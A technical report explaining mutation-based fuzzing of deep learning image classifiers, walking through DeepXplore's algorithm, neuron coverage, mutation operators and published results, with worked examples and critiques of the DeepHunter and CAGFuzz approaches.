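# Mutation-based fuzzing of deep learning models: DeepXplore, DeepHunter, CAGFuzz and the cost of small steps

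## What it means to fuzz an image classifier

Mutation-based fuzzing tests software by altering inputs that the software handles correctly and running it on the altered versions until it gets one wrong. Programmers have long used it on ordinary programs such as file parsers. Since 2017 researchers have also used it on deep neural networks, mostly image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list.

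*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) shows two images of the same stretch of road, the second slightly darker than the first. A network built to Nvidia's DAVE-2 self-driving design correctly steers left on the first image but steers right, into the guardrail, on the darker one. This network is not strictly a classifier, because it outputs a steering angle, but the same testing idea applies to classifiers. Because the road is the same in both images, nobody had to label the second one to know that the answer was wrong. A conventional test set of human-labelled photographs would have exposed the fault only if someone had happened to photograph that road in that light.

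Collecting and labelling such photographs is slow and expensive, and *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) still gives that as the main reason to fuzz. A tester starts from an existing image, called a seed, and alters it to produce a mutant. The rule for altering it, here darkening, is called a mutation operator.

### The loop

The procedure comes from coverage-guided fuzzers for ordinary software, such as AFL and libFuzzer. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, describe it as a cycle of four steps:

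1. Choose a seed from a pool.
2. Mutate it a number of times, for instance by flipping bits, replacing blocks of bytes or crossing two files.
3. Run the target program on each mutant and record which parts of the code it executes.
4. Report any mutant that crashes the program, and add to the pool any mutant that reached code no earlier input had reached.

The cycle repeats until the computing budget runs out. The second half of step 4 is the cleverest part. A parser rejects most corrupted files at its first check. If one mutant gets past that check and the fuzzer keeps it, later mutants made from it may also get past it, so progress accumulates. Xie and colleagues argue that without such feedback, a fuzzer fills its queue with mutants that bring nothing new, and the interesting ones get lost among them.

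The parts map fairly directly onto a neural network. The network replaces the program, an image replaces the file, and some measure of the network's internal activity replaces code coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers from October 2017 to April 2025 and draws the same cycle as the field's typical workflow. The cycle is still in use, and Vekariya and colleagues ran their 2026 experiments on a modified version of DeepHunter. They admit only seeds that the network classifies correctly, because an image it already gets wrong is a known failure and needs no fuzzing.

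Mutation-based fuzzing is easily confused with mutation testing, which alters the thing under test instead of the input. In ordinary software, a tester makes small changes to the source code and checks whether the existing tests notice. A test that fails on an altered program has "killed" that mutant, and the share of mutants killed is used to grade the test suite. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes versions for neural networks that delete neurons, swap activation functions, or change weights and biases. Other versions corrupt the training data or the training program. In this report, "mutant" always means a changed input given to an unchanged model, rather than a damaged model as in the mutation testing literature.

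### Deciding that an answer is wrong

Software fuzzers can detect failures easily when a program crashes. An image classifier, however, returns a label for any array of pixels of the right size, and a wrong label looks just like a right one. Numerical errors inside the network are an exception, and are about the closest a classifier comes to crashing. Huang and colleagues mention TensorFuzz, a fuzzer that searches for these errors, among other things. To detect ordinary misclassification, the tester needs an oracle, a rule that decides whether the model's answer is wrong. Two kinds of oracle are the most common.

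DeepXplore detects errors through disagreement between models. Pei and colleagues took three networks for each of five datasets and used DeepXplore to search for inputs on which one network's output differed from the others'. This is differential testing, which software engineers had already used to find logic bugs without a written specification. It needs no labels, provided that the networks agree on the seed input. It does need several models for the same task, and Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione (2019) object in *CAGFuzz* that similar systems are hard to find. Disagreement between classifiers also shows only that at least one of them is wrong, not which one, and the method misses any mistake they all share.

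The other oracle needs only one model and compares its predictions before and after a change to the image. If the change preserves what the picture shows, the label should stay the same, so a changed label counts as an error. DeepHunter uses this principle, which Xie and colleagues call metamorphic mutation. The test is valid only if the change does preserve the meaning. For example, a handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a classifier that changes its answer is right, but the oracle counts this as an error. DeepHunter tries to avoid such cases with conservative limits on each operator. Zhang and colleagues instead use a second network to extract features from the two images, and treat a close match as confirmation that the old label still applies. A similarity score between two outputs of another neural network may not be enough to support that conclusion.

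A failing input is any mutant that the oracle marks as wrongly handled. It may or may not be a valid input, one that people would still recognise as a realistic example of the seed's class. Darkening a photograph to solid black will probably change the label, but the tester learns nothing useful about the model from it. Xie and colleagues note that very small changes keep the meaning but seldom produce a failure, while very large ones produce more failures, many of them meaningless. Software fuzzers have a milder version of this problem because the program itself rejects many malformed files early on, whereas a classifier labels even the solid black image.

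### Neuron coverage

The loop also needs a measure of novelty. Code coverage does not work as one, because a classifier runs the same lines of arithmetic on every picture and only the numbers passing through them change. Pei and colleagues found that, for most of the deep learning systems they tested, a single randomly chosen input executed 100 per cent of the code but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons.

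A neuron in this sense is a small computing unit that takes numbers from the units connected to it, applies a function, and passes one number on. Pei and colleagues count a neuron as activated if that number exceeds a threshold, and they define neuron coverage as the share of neurons that a set of test inputs activates. For a test set *T*, a network with neurons *N*, and a threshold *t*:

$$\mathrm{NCov}(T)=\frac{\left|\{\,n\in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x)>t \ \text{ for at least one } x\in T\,\}\right|}{|N|}$$

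The worked example is a toy network of eight neurons that sorts pictures into cars and faces. With the activation threshold at 0, a picture of a red car activates five of the eight neurons, so neuron coverage is 5/8 = 0.625.

The formula above differs from the printed one in a single symbol. The paper prints "for all" (∀), but its prose describes counting the distinct neurons that the test inputs activate together, which requires "for at least one" (∃). Suppose that a second picture activates four neurons in the toy network, three of which the red car had already activated. Under the correct reading, coverage rises to 6/8 = 0.75. Under the printed reading, only the three shared neurons count, and coverage drops to 3/8 = 0.375. Adding an input could never raise coverage under the printed reading, so the measure would be useless for deciding which mutants to keep. Zhang and colleagues repeat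 the misprint in 2019, while Huang and colleagues give a general coverage formula with the right quantifier. Working fuzzers also use the correct reading. For example, the baseline in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) keeps a map of which neurons have ever fired.

Coverage percentages from different papers are hard to compare even when they use the same formula. Researchers can choose the threshold, and Guo and colleagues give 0.5 and 0.75 as typical values, while the toy example used 0. The denominator also varies, since Pei and colleagues count every neuron in the network and Huang and colleagues count only those in the hidden layers. For ResNet-20, a standard network, on the CIFAR-10 image set, Xie and colleagues report 2,570 neurons and Zhang and colleagues report 4,861, although both list it as having 70 layers.

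Fuzzers also differ in how they use coverage to decide whether to keep a mutant. In its global mode, the 2026 batch fuzzer keeps a mutant if it activates a neuron that no earlier input had activated, much as a software fuzzer keeps a file that takes a new path. Zhang and colleagues compare each mutant only with the image it came from. In their example, the original activates 32 of 100 neurons and the mutant 35, so they count the mutant as adding coverage. The two rules can give different results. If other images had already activated all 35 of those neurons, the global rule would discard the mutant. A mutant that activated only 30 neurons, including one that no earlier input had activated, would pass the global rule but fail the comparison with its parent.

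Neuron coverage was the first criterion of its kind, and Guo and colleagues list dozens of successors. One of the more widely used, *k*-multisection coverage, divides the range of values that each neuron produced on the training data into *k* equal sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. It therefore registers differences that a single threshold misses. Fuzzers use all of these criteria on the assumption that inputs that exercise more of the network's behaviour are more likely to expose errors. Researchers have disputed this assumption since at least 2021.

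### Which tools run the full loop

DeepXplore is a fuzzer only in the broad sense that it starts from seeds and changes them until something fails. It chooses the changes by following gradients, calculating which change to the pixels would most increase a score and moving the image that way. The score increases with both disagreement between the networks and the activation of a neuron not yet covered. DeepXplore adds each failing input it finds to the output set and goes on to the next seed, without returning anything it produces to the seed pool.

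DeepHunter runs the whole cycle. It picks images from a pool, applies randomly chosen operators, records failures, and adds the remaining mutants to the pool if they raise coverage. CAGFuzz runs the same cycle with a trained image generator as its mutation operator, except that its published algorithm doesn't check for failures. The loop collects mutants that raise coverage, and Zhang and colleagues count the misclassifications in a separate experiment.

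This affects what happens to an intermediate input, a mutant that the model still classifies correctly but that leads toward a failing input. DeepXplore replaces it at the next gradient update, while DeepHunter may keep such an image as a parent for many later mutants.

### Step size and total perturbation

Both approaches reach a failing input through several changes. Step size is how much one application of an operator, or one gradient update, changes the input. Total perturbation is the difference between the final mutant and its seed.

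Suppose pixels run from 0 (black) to 255 (white) and the operator subtracts the same amount from every pixel. The model answers correctly until the image is 37 levels darker than the seed, and wrongly from there on. With a step size of 4, the model is still right on the ninth mutant, which is 36 levels darker, and fails on the tenth, which is 40 levels darker. That takes ten executions (runs of the model on one input) and produces nine intermediate inputs. With a step size of 20, the model fails on the second mutant, which is already 40 levels darker, after two executions and one intermediate input.

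| Step size | Executions until failure | Intermediate inputs | Total perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 10 | 9 | 40 levels |
| 20 levels | 2 | 1 | 40 levels |

The two failing images are identical. Whether a person would still recognise the road depends on the total change of 40 levels, while the number of executions depends on the size of the steps. Large steps can also produce little total change. For example, a fuzzer that darkens an image by 20 levels and then brightens it by 20 returns to its seed, except for any pixels clipped at black.

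Limits meant to protect validity should therefore apply to the total change, so that many small changes cannot add up to exceed them. The Basic Iterative Method, an attack on classifiers that Zhang and colleagues describe, applies many small gradient steps and clips the image after each one so that no pixel differs from the original by more than a fixed amount. DeepHunter measures pixel changes against the seed, or a rotated or otherwise repositioned version of it, not just the previous mutant.

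The total change can be measured in more than one way. Darkening the whole image by 40 levels changes every pixel a little, while a black patch over one corner changes a few pixels a lot. Xie and colleagues distinguish these cases with two standard measures: L0, the number of pixels changed, and L∞, the largest change to any pixel. Vekariya and colleagues drop strict limits of this sort because fog, rain and motion blur can exceed them, yet a car's camera will meet these conditions. Their objection is to limits on a mutant's total distance from its seed and doesn't address the size of each step. In DeepXplore, the step size is an explicit setting. Pei and colleagues warn that a large value may make the search oscillate around its target, while a small one may need more iterations to get there.

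## Generating failing inputs with DeepXplore

DeepXplore calculates each change to an image from the networks' internal values, so a tester cannot use it on a model available only through a web service.

### The algorithm step by step

Pei and colleagues set out the procedure in a short listing, Algorithm 1. Besides the networks and the seeds, the tester supplies four settings (λ1, λ2, *s* and *t*) and a target for neuron coverage. The program then works as follows:

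1. Take the next seed, going back to the start of the set when it runs out. All the networks must give the seed the same label, *c*.
2. Pick one network at random. The search will try to push this network away from *c* while keeping the others on *c*.
3. Pick at random a neuron that no saved image has activated so far.
4. Calculate the joint objective, a score that combines the networks' confidence in *c* with the output of the chosen neuron. Then calculate its gradient, which gives the change in the score if each pixel became slightly brighter.
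5. Alter the gradient to satisfy an image constraint, for example that all pixels must change by the same amount.
6. Multiply the altered gradient by the step size *s* and add the result to the image.
7. Run every network on the new image. If they still agree, pick a neuron again and make another update from the new image. If they disagree, save the image, record which neurons it activated, and go on to the next seed.
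8. Stop once the saved images together reach the target coverage.

DeepXplore saves only the last image of each run. It updates its coverage record only when it saves an image, so it doesn't count the neurons that the intermediate images activate.

The loop in the published algorithm runs forever if a seed never produces a disagreement between the models. In one experiment, Pei and colleagues stopped after 1,000 updates, and anyone running the algorithm needs a similar limit.

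DeepXplore calculates gradients much as training does, but uses them to adjust the image instead of the network's weights. This works well for changes such as darkening, which are simple arithmetic on pixels. In a shortened 2019 version of the paper, Pei and colleagues concede that snow and rain are much harder to express as gradients. They add that if such a search finds no errors, this does not guarantee that the model has none.

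### The objective and its four settings

For a current image *x*, DeepXplore tries to increase this quantity:

$$\mathrm{obj}(x)=\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]\;-\;\lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]\;+\;\lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here *F_k(x)[c]* is the probability that network *k* assigns to the shared label *c*, and *j* is the network picked at random. The sum is the other networks' total confidence in *c*. Because *F_j(x)[c]* is subtracted, the score rises as network *j* loses confidence in *c*. The last term, *f_n(x)*, is the output of the chosen neuron *n*.

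| Setting | What it controls | Value for the image models in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| λ1 | Weight on lowering the picked network's confidence, against keeping the others confident | 1 |
| λ2 | Weight on activating a new neuron, against finding a disagreement | 0.1 |
| *s* | Size of each update to the image | 10 |
| *t* | Output above which a neuron counts as activated | 0 |

Pei and colleagues chose these values by experiment to get a high rate of differences and high coverage, so their results are for the tuned tool. The best value of λ1 varied between datasets. On handwritten digits, raising it from 0.5 to 3 cut the average time to the first disagreement from 0.28 to 0.17 seconds. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the search was fastest at 2 (1.21 seconds) and slowed to 1.72 seconds at 3.

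A threshold of 0 causes a problem in networks built from ReLU units, a common type of neuron that outputs 0 whenever its combined input is negative. If the chosen neuron's input is well below zero on the current image, changing a pixel slightly still leaves its output at 0, so the coverage term adds nothing to the gradient. The update then depends entirely on the networks' confidence.

### One update worked by hand

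Suppose networks A and B sort pictures into cars and faces. For a seed picture of a car, A gives "car" a probability of 0.80 and B gives it 0.70. DeepXplore picks B as the network whose probability for "car" it will try to lower, and picks a neuron whose output is 0.20, below a threshold of 0.5. The settings are λ1 = 1, λ2 = 0.1 and *s* = 10, and the constraint allows only uniform changes in brightness. The objective starts at 0.80 − 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.12.

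Now suppose that brightening the whole picture by one level would raise A's probability by 0.001, raise B's by 0.012, and lower the neuron's output by 0.02. The objective would change by 0.001 − 0.012 − 0.1 × 0.02 = −0.013 per level. The negative sign means that darkening the picture increases the objective. The lighting constraint uses only this direction, so DeepXplore subtracts 10 levels from every pixel. If the slopes stay the same, two updates go like this:

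| Image | A's probability of "car" | B's probability of "car" | Neuron output | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 10 levels darker | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 20 levels darker | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

After one update, both networks still classify the picture as "car", so DeepXplore updates it again. After the second update, B gives "face" a probability of 0.54, and the two networks now give different labels. DeepXplore saves this picture, which is 20 levels darker, and records the neuron as covered because its output has passed 0.5. It does not save the picture that is 10 levels darker.

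In this example, darkening the picture serves both goals. Suppose instead that brightening raises the neuron's output by 0.02 per level. With λ2 = 0.1 the slope is −0.011 + 0.002 = −0.009, and DeepXplore still darkens the picture. With λ2 = 1 the slope is −0.011 + 0.02 = +0.009, so DeepXplore brightens the picture, which raises B's confidence that it shows a car. A heavy weight on coverage can therefore move the search away from a failure it could have reached in two updates.

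### Results from 2017

Pei and colleagues' fifteen networks were trained on five datasets. Three contain images, and the other two contain features of PDF files and Android apps, which the networks classify as malicious or harmless. For each run, the researchers drew 2,000 seeds at random from the test set. In this experiment, they allowed only lighting changes for the image models.

| Dataset | Networks | Differences found |
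|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Udacity (road scenes) | Three variants of DAVE-2 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| Contagio/VirusTotal (PDF files) | Networks with two, three and four hidden layers | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Drebin (Android apps) | Three networks of different sizes | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

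The count for LeNet-5 is equivalent to 41 per cent of its seeds, and the count for ResNet-50 to 99.8 per cent. This doesn't make ResNet-50 the worse network. ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them similar, and a small change in brightness might be enough to change one network's prediction from one breed of dog to another. That disagreement counts the same in the table as a car steering into a guardrail.

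On average, DeepXplore found a failing input within one second on a laptop with an ordinary graphics card. Pei and colleagues report the number of seeds and the running time, but not the number of executions, so the yield cannot be calculated from their results. The search takes little time compared with training. Training VGG-16 could take seven days on a single graphics card, while computing the predictions and gradients for one image took about 120 milliseconds on the same card.

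The researchers also added 100 of the failing images to the 60,000 MNIST training images and trained the three LeNet networks for five more epochs (passes through the data). To avoid labelling by hand, they gave each new image the label that most of the networks chose. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 per cent more than when they added the same number of random test images or adversarial images (images with tiny changes designed to fool a classifier).

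The paper's abstract shortens this to an improvement of "up to 3%", which is easy to misread as a gain over the original networks. Those networks already scored between 98.33 and 98.96 per cent on the standard test set, so they had less than two points left to gain.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) object in *RobOT* that DeepXplore and several later tools judged retraining by accuracy on validation data, although people often cite such results as evidence of robustness. *RobOT* measures robustness as accuracy on adversarial examples that a chosen attack makes from the validation set. A network could improve on ordinary digits and remain just as easy to fool, so DeepXplore's 2017 accuracy gain is weak evidence of robustness.

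Pei and colleagues also used DeepXplore to find corrupted training data. They trained one LeNet-5 on clean digits and another on a copy of the data in which 30 per cent of the 9s were labelled 1. They generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, then searched the training set for the most similar images. This identified 95.6 per cent of the mislabelled digits. The method needs a network trained on clean data for comparison, which someone who suspects their data is corrupt may not have.

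### What the coverage term contributes

Pei and colleagues added the coverage term to make the failing images more varied, arguing that a search for disagreement alone might keep finding the same fault in slightly different forms. To support the idea that neuron activity reflects what a network is doing, they compared pairs of digit images in LeNet-5, which has 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 of them. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 activated neurons on average, and images of different digits shared 45.9. This shows that activation depends on the class of the image, but it doesn't show that activating more neurons exposes more errors.

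With test sets of equal size, DeepXplore covered 34.4 per cent more neurons on average than random test images and 33.2 per cent more than adversarial images. This is expected, because neither of the other methods tries to raise coverage.

DeepXplore also reached 100 per cent coverage quickly, in about 7 seconds from 9 seeds on the MNIST networks and about 44 seconds from 35 seeds on the ImageNet networks. These figures exclude the fully connected layers, in which each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. Pei and colleagues left those layers out because some neurons in them were very hard to activate in the MNIST, ImageNet and driving networks.

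Even so, the speed is a reason to doubt that testing should stop at full coverage. Nine seeds were enough to cover the MNIST networks by this measure, but 2,000 seeds produced between 827 and 1,968 differences on the same networks, so a tester who stopped at full coverage would have missed nearly all of them.

The most direct evidence comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what it contributes. Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 2,000 MNIST seeds with the coverage term switched off (λ2 = 0) and on (λ2 = 1). They ran this comparison three times, with an activation threshold of 0.25.

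| Run | Differences found, off → on | Average distance from seed, off → on | Neuron coverage, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 | 69.4% → 70.6% |
| 2 | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 | 66.7% → 67.8% |
| 3 | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 | 68.9% → 70.2% |

Over the three runs, the coverage term reduced the number of failing images by about 12 per cent and raised coverage by little more than one percentage point. In a separate test, raising the term's weight, λ2, from 0.5 to 3 lengthened the average time to the first disagreement on all five datasets, though only from 0.19 to 0.26 seconds on MNIST.

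Pei and colleagues consider the trade worthwhile because the L1 distance from the seed went up, and they call this distance "diversity". L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. A hundred digits that were all 50 levels darker than their seeds would score higher than a mixture of some 10 levels darker and others 10 levels brighter, although the mixture is more varied. The result therefore shows that the coverage term pushed images further from their seeds, but not that the images exposed a wider range of faults.

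Their broader point still holds. The number of failing images is a poor measure of success, because a tester can produce thousands of failures by making tiny changes to a single failing image. In *DiffGAN*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) later found a similar trade-off with a better measure of variety. They searched for disagreements between pairs of image classifiers, using a trained image generator and a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best candidates. Instead of neuron coverage, they used one score that rewarded disagreement and another that rewarded differences among the generated images.

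For one pair of networks on CIFAR-10, searching for disagreement alone found 109,146 images. Adding the diversity score cut this to 80,700 but roughly tripled a measure of how widely the images differed in their visual features. A second pair of networks showed much the same pattern. A tester can therefore increase variety directly by comparing the images with one another, although this finds fewer failing images. The 2017 ablation gives little reason to use neuron coverage instead. Someone who wants as many disagreements as possible from DeepXplore should start with λ2 at 0 and raise it only if the results look repetitive.

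### Limits of disagreement as an oracle

Pei and colleagues see little difficulty in needing several networks, because developers often train more than one for the same problem anyway. The search slows down as the networks become more alike. Pei and colleagues' argument is most convincing when the test is meant to compare models. Aghababaeyan and colleagues give as examples choosing between rival models, checking a compressed model against the original, and checking an update against the previous version.

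A team with a single model would have to train a second one just to test the first, which is considerable extra work. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) describes a successor, DLFuzz, that avoids this by comparing each mutant with its original image.

Researchers still use the disagreement oracle. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, generated 10,000 digit images from seeds on which LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 agreed. The two networks disagreed on an average of 2,756 of these images. That count doesn't show how often both networks gave the same wrong answer.

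Pei and colleagues thought that such shared mistakes would be rare, because developers build and train most networks independently. Later measurements make this hard to accept. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that sixteen standard ImageNet networks seemed to follow fairly similar strategies despite large differences in design. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) reported that networks that have learned similar features make the same mistakes far more often than chance would predict.

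Changing the design or the training labels may not help much either. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), classifiers still tended to make similar judgments when the researchers varied the labels or the backbone, the main image-processing part of the network. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a strong correlation between the errors of two neural networks on CIFAR-10.

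These studies used existing image sets rather than a fuzzer's mutants, so they do not show how many failures DeepXplore misses. But the networks DeepXplore was tested on were far from independent. The three LeNets belong to one family and were trained on the same digits, and the three driving networks are variants of one design. The objective makes the problem worse because it increases when the other networks become more confident in the original label, so the search tends to move away from images that would mislead all the networks at once.

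*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which compares language models, treats agreement between models as weak evidence of correctness because they share training data, but treats disagreement as strong evidence that an output deserves a closer look. The same caution suits image classifiers, so a DeepXplore run that finds no disagreements should not count as proof that the classifiers are correct.

When networks disagree, a tester with at least three can use a majority vote to decide which is at fault, as Pei and colleagues did for retraining, but two networks can't produce a majority. The tester can also assume that the label all the networks gave the seed is still correct, and blame any network that now gives a different one. DeepHunter makes the same assumption with a single model, and it can fail if the networks were wrong about the seed. Suppose that all three networks read a badly written 4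 as a 9, and that one of them correctly reads it as a 4 after the tester darkens the image. With either method, the tester would blame the only network that was right.

Determining which network is wrong when two disagree takes human labels. Aghababaeyan and colleagues paid a company to label 9,600 generated digits. Using these labels, they examined samples of the valid disagreements and found cases where only the first network was right, cases where only the second was right, and cases where both were wrong in different ways.

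Some disagreements have no right answer because the image is no longer recognisable. In the same study, human evaluators examined samples from DRfuzz, which finds disagreements by mutating seeds, and judged 58 to 82 per cent of them valid, depending on the pair of networks. DeepXplore relies on its image constraints to prevent such cases, so any unrecognisable images they let through can inflate its failure counts.

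## Lighting, occlusion and blackout as mutation operators

DeepXplore's gradient has a separate value for every pixel. Adding those values straight to the image would scatter noise over the whole picture, which doesn't resemble anything a camera would normally record. Pei and colleagues therefore alter the gradient first, using one of three rules that act as DeepXplore's mutation operators for images:

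- Lighting changes every pixel by the same amount. DeepXplore averages the whole gradient, then brightens the image if the average is positive and darkens it if the average is negative.
- Occlusion applies the gradient only inside one rectangle of *m* × *n* pixels. Each pixel in the rectangle changes by its own amount, and the rest of the image stays as it was.
- Blackout picks a small square patch at each update. If the average gradient in the patch is positive, DeepXplore sets the gradient there to zero and nothing changes. Otherwise it applies the gradient to the patch. Different updates use different patches, so dark specks build up around the image.

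The three operators imitate a change in the light, an object blocking part of the camera's view, and dirt on the lens. Apart from one figure of example images, Pei and colleagues used only lighting in their image experiments, so their failure counts don't measure how well occlusion and blackout work.

### One gradient, three images

Suppose the seed *x* is a 4 by 4 greyscale image of a bright vertical stroke with a grey edge, on a nearly black background. The gradient *g* is invented, with values large enough to make the arithmetic visible:

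$$x=\begin{bmatrix}0&120&250&5\\10&130&240&0\\5&125&245&10\\0&115&230&5\end{bmatrix}\qquad g=\begin{bmatrix}1&-2&2&-1\\0&-3&3&-2\\-1&-4&-2&1\\2&-3&-1&-2\end{bmatrix}$$

The step size is 10. For occlusion, the rectangle covers the top two rows of the middle two columns. For blackout, the patch is the bottom right quarter. One update with each operator gives these images:

$$\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}0&110&240&0\\0&120&230&0\\0&115&235&0\\0&105&220&0\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{lighting}}\quad\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}0&100&255&5\\10&100&255&0\\5&125&245&10\\0&115&230&5\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{occlusion}}\quad\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}0&120&250&5\\10&130&240&0\\5&125&225&20\\0&115&220&0\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{blackout}}$$

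With lighting, the sixteen gradient values average −0.75, so every pixel should darken by 10 levels. Six background pixels would fall below 0, so they are set to 0, which is called clipping. Clipping removes the faint variation in the background, so brightening the image by 10 would turn the whole background to 10 instead of restoring it.

With occlusion, the two grey pixels in the rectangle drop to 100. The two bright ones would rise to 270, so they clip at 255. The rectangle therefore sharpens the edge instead of hiding this part of the stroke.

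With blackout, DeepXplore accepts the patch because its average gradient is −1. But one of the four gradients is positive, so its pixel brightens from 10 to 20. Pei and colleagues say that blackout only lets pixels get darker, though their printed rule checks only the patch's average gradient. A simple fix is to replace every gradient in an accepted patch with −1, which changes the pixels to 235 and 0 in the upper row and 220 and 0 in the lower row. If DeepXplore had picked the top right quarter instead, where the average gradient is +0.5, the image would not have changed.

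### Two problems of scale

Real gradients are usually much smaller than the invented one. If brightening a pixel by one level raises a probability by 0.001, a step size of 10 changes that pixel by only 0.01 of a level, and the change is lost when the program rounds to whole numbers. Lighting avoids this problem because it uses only the sign of the average. The published algorithm doesn't show a separate step for rescaling the gradient, so anyone implementing occlusion needs to add one. For example, dividing the gradient by its largest absolute value makes the most sensitive pixel change by exactly the step size.

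The opposite problem arises when a program stores pixels as numbers from 0 to 1, because a lighting step of 10 then turns the whole image black or white in a single update. A tester should compare the image before and after one update to see how much the pixel values changed.

One 2017 result suggests that the updates may not have worked quite as described. Pei and colleagues tested pairs of LeNet-1 networks whose training sets differed by 100 images, and needed an average of 616 updates to find a disagreement. They report that this experiment used lighting changes and that their usual step size was 10. If every update moved all the pixels by 10 levels out of 255, a digit image would be completely black or white after 26 updates in one direction. Either the search kept reversing direction or the actual changes were much smaller.

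### What each operator can reach

The table assumes a step size of 10, pixels from 0 to 255, and the repaired version of blackout.

| | Lighting | Occlusion | Blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent directions | One, brighter or darker | One per pixel in the rectangle: 100 for a 10 × 10 rectangle in greyscale, 300 in colour | One per patch position, darker only: 625 for 4 × 4 patches on a 28 × 28 digit |
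| Change per update | 10 levels everywhere | 10 times the gradient at each pixel in the rectangle | 10 levels in one patch, or nothing |
| Saturation | Image all black or all white after at most 26 updates in one direction | Every pixel in the rectangle at 0 or 255 | A patch turns black after at most 26 accepted updates in the same place |

Lighting can produce at most 26 darker and 26 brighter images from a seed, so a tester can run the networks on all of them and hardly needs a gradient. A gradient search would typically find a failure sooner if one were close to the seed. But if it has moved steadily in one direction for 26 updates without finding one, more updates in that direction will not help.

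Occlusion can change an image in many more directions than lighting can, so it has a better chance of changing a network's answer. The rectangle's position has to stay fixed while the program works on one seed, or the image will have several altered areas. The rectangle's size should suit the size of the images. A 10 × 10 rectangle covers 13 per cent of a 28 × 28 digit but only 0.2 per cent of a 224 × 224 photograph.

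Blackout can waste many executions because, when DeepXplore rejects a patch, the published algorithm still reruns every network on the unchanged image. If half the patches have a positive average gradient, half the updates leave the image unchanged. The program has already calculated the gradient for the whole image, so it could keep drawing positions until it found an acceptable patch, with almost no extra computation. With handwritten digits, it should also skip patches that are already black, which make up most of the image.

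### How realistic the changes are

Adding the same amount to every pixel only roughly imitates a change in lighting. Halving the light in a scene roughly halves the light reaching each part of the camera's sensor. Ignoring the camera's own processing, pixels of 20 and 200 would become 10 and 100, whereas subtracting 10 gives 10 and 190. Brightening by a fixed amount turns deep shadows grey, which looks more like haze than sunshine. Real lighting is also uneven, with shadows and glare that a uniform shift can't produce.

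The problem is worse for digit images because their background is already at 0 and their strokes are at or near 255, so any uniform shift pushes one of them out of range. Darkening dims the strokes against an unchanged background, and brightening turns the background grey while the strokes stay white.

Occlusion is the least realistic of the three operators. A hand or leaf in front of a camera hides what is behind it, and its colours don't depend on the network under test. DeepXplore's rectangle starts as a slightly altered piece of the original scene and, over many updates, tends towards a speckled pattern chosen to change the network's output. In colour images, the speckle can be coloured because the red, green and blue values can change separately.

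Pei and colleagues say that the rectangle could represent an attacker blocking part of the camera, and its pattern does resemble a sticker designed to fool a classifier. But a printed copy might not work, because the lighting and the material would change its colours. A better test for ordinary obstructions would be to fill the rectangle with a single colour and try it in different positions. This may produce fewer failures, but they would be easier to interpret.

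Dirt on a lens is too close to be in focus, so it usually appears as a soft, partly transparent smudge. Blackout's patches are sharp black squares, which look more plausible only in that they end up dark.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used a variational autoencoder to check the output of DeepXplore and two other test generators for invalid images. This type of network learns what the training images look like and estimates how well a new image fits. On average, it rejected 42 per cent of the images as invalid.

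That average covers all three tools, so it doesn't show how lighting, occlusion and blackout compare. The autoencoder's validity check also differs from human judgment, because people can easily read a white digit on a grey background even if the training set contains none.

### Running the operators

Pei and colleagues published their code with a separate folder for each dataset, and the user runs `gen_diff.py` in the relevant folder. The listed requirements are Python 2.7.12, TensorFlow 1.3.0 and Keras 2.0.8, although the paper's experiments used TensorFlow 1.0.1 and Keras 2.0.3. These versions are old enough that a tester will probably need an isolated environment or a rewritten copy of the code.

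Neither the instructions nor the paper's description of the operators gives default patch sizes. The instructions also give no iteration limit, and the published algorithm has none. Anyone reporting results should therefore state the patch size, iteration limit and step size they used. The instructions also advise fixing the random seeds in both Python and NumPy, because otherwise two runs with the same settings can produce different images.

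### Failures to look out for

An all-black image is the easiest bad result to recognise. Each network still labels it as some digit, and DeepXplore counts a failure if the labels differ. Before starting, a tester can run all the networks on one all-black image and one all-white image. If the labels differ on either, the lighting operator could produce a reported failure from almost any seed by shifting its brightness far enough towards that image.

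A limit on the total change in brightness prevents most of these cases. Comparing the range of pixel values in the mutant and its seed also helps. A mutant with a small fraction of the seed's range has lost most of its contrast and should not count as a failure until someone has looked at it.

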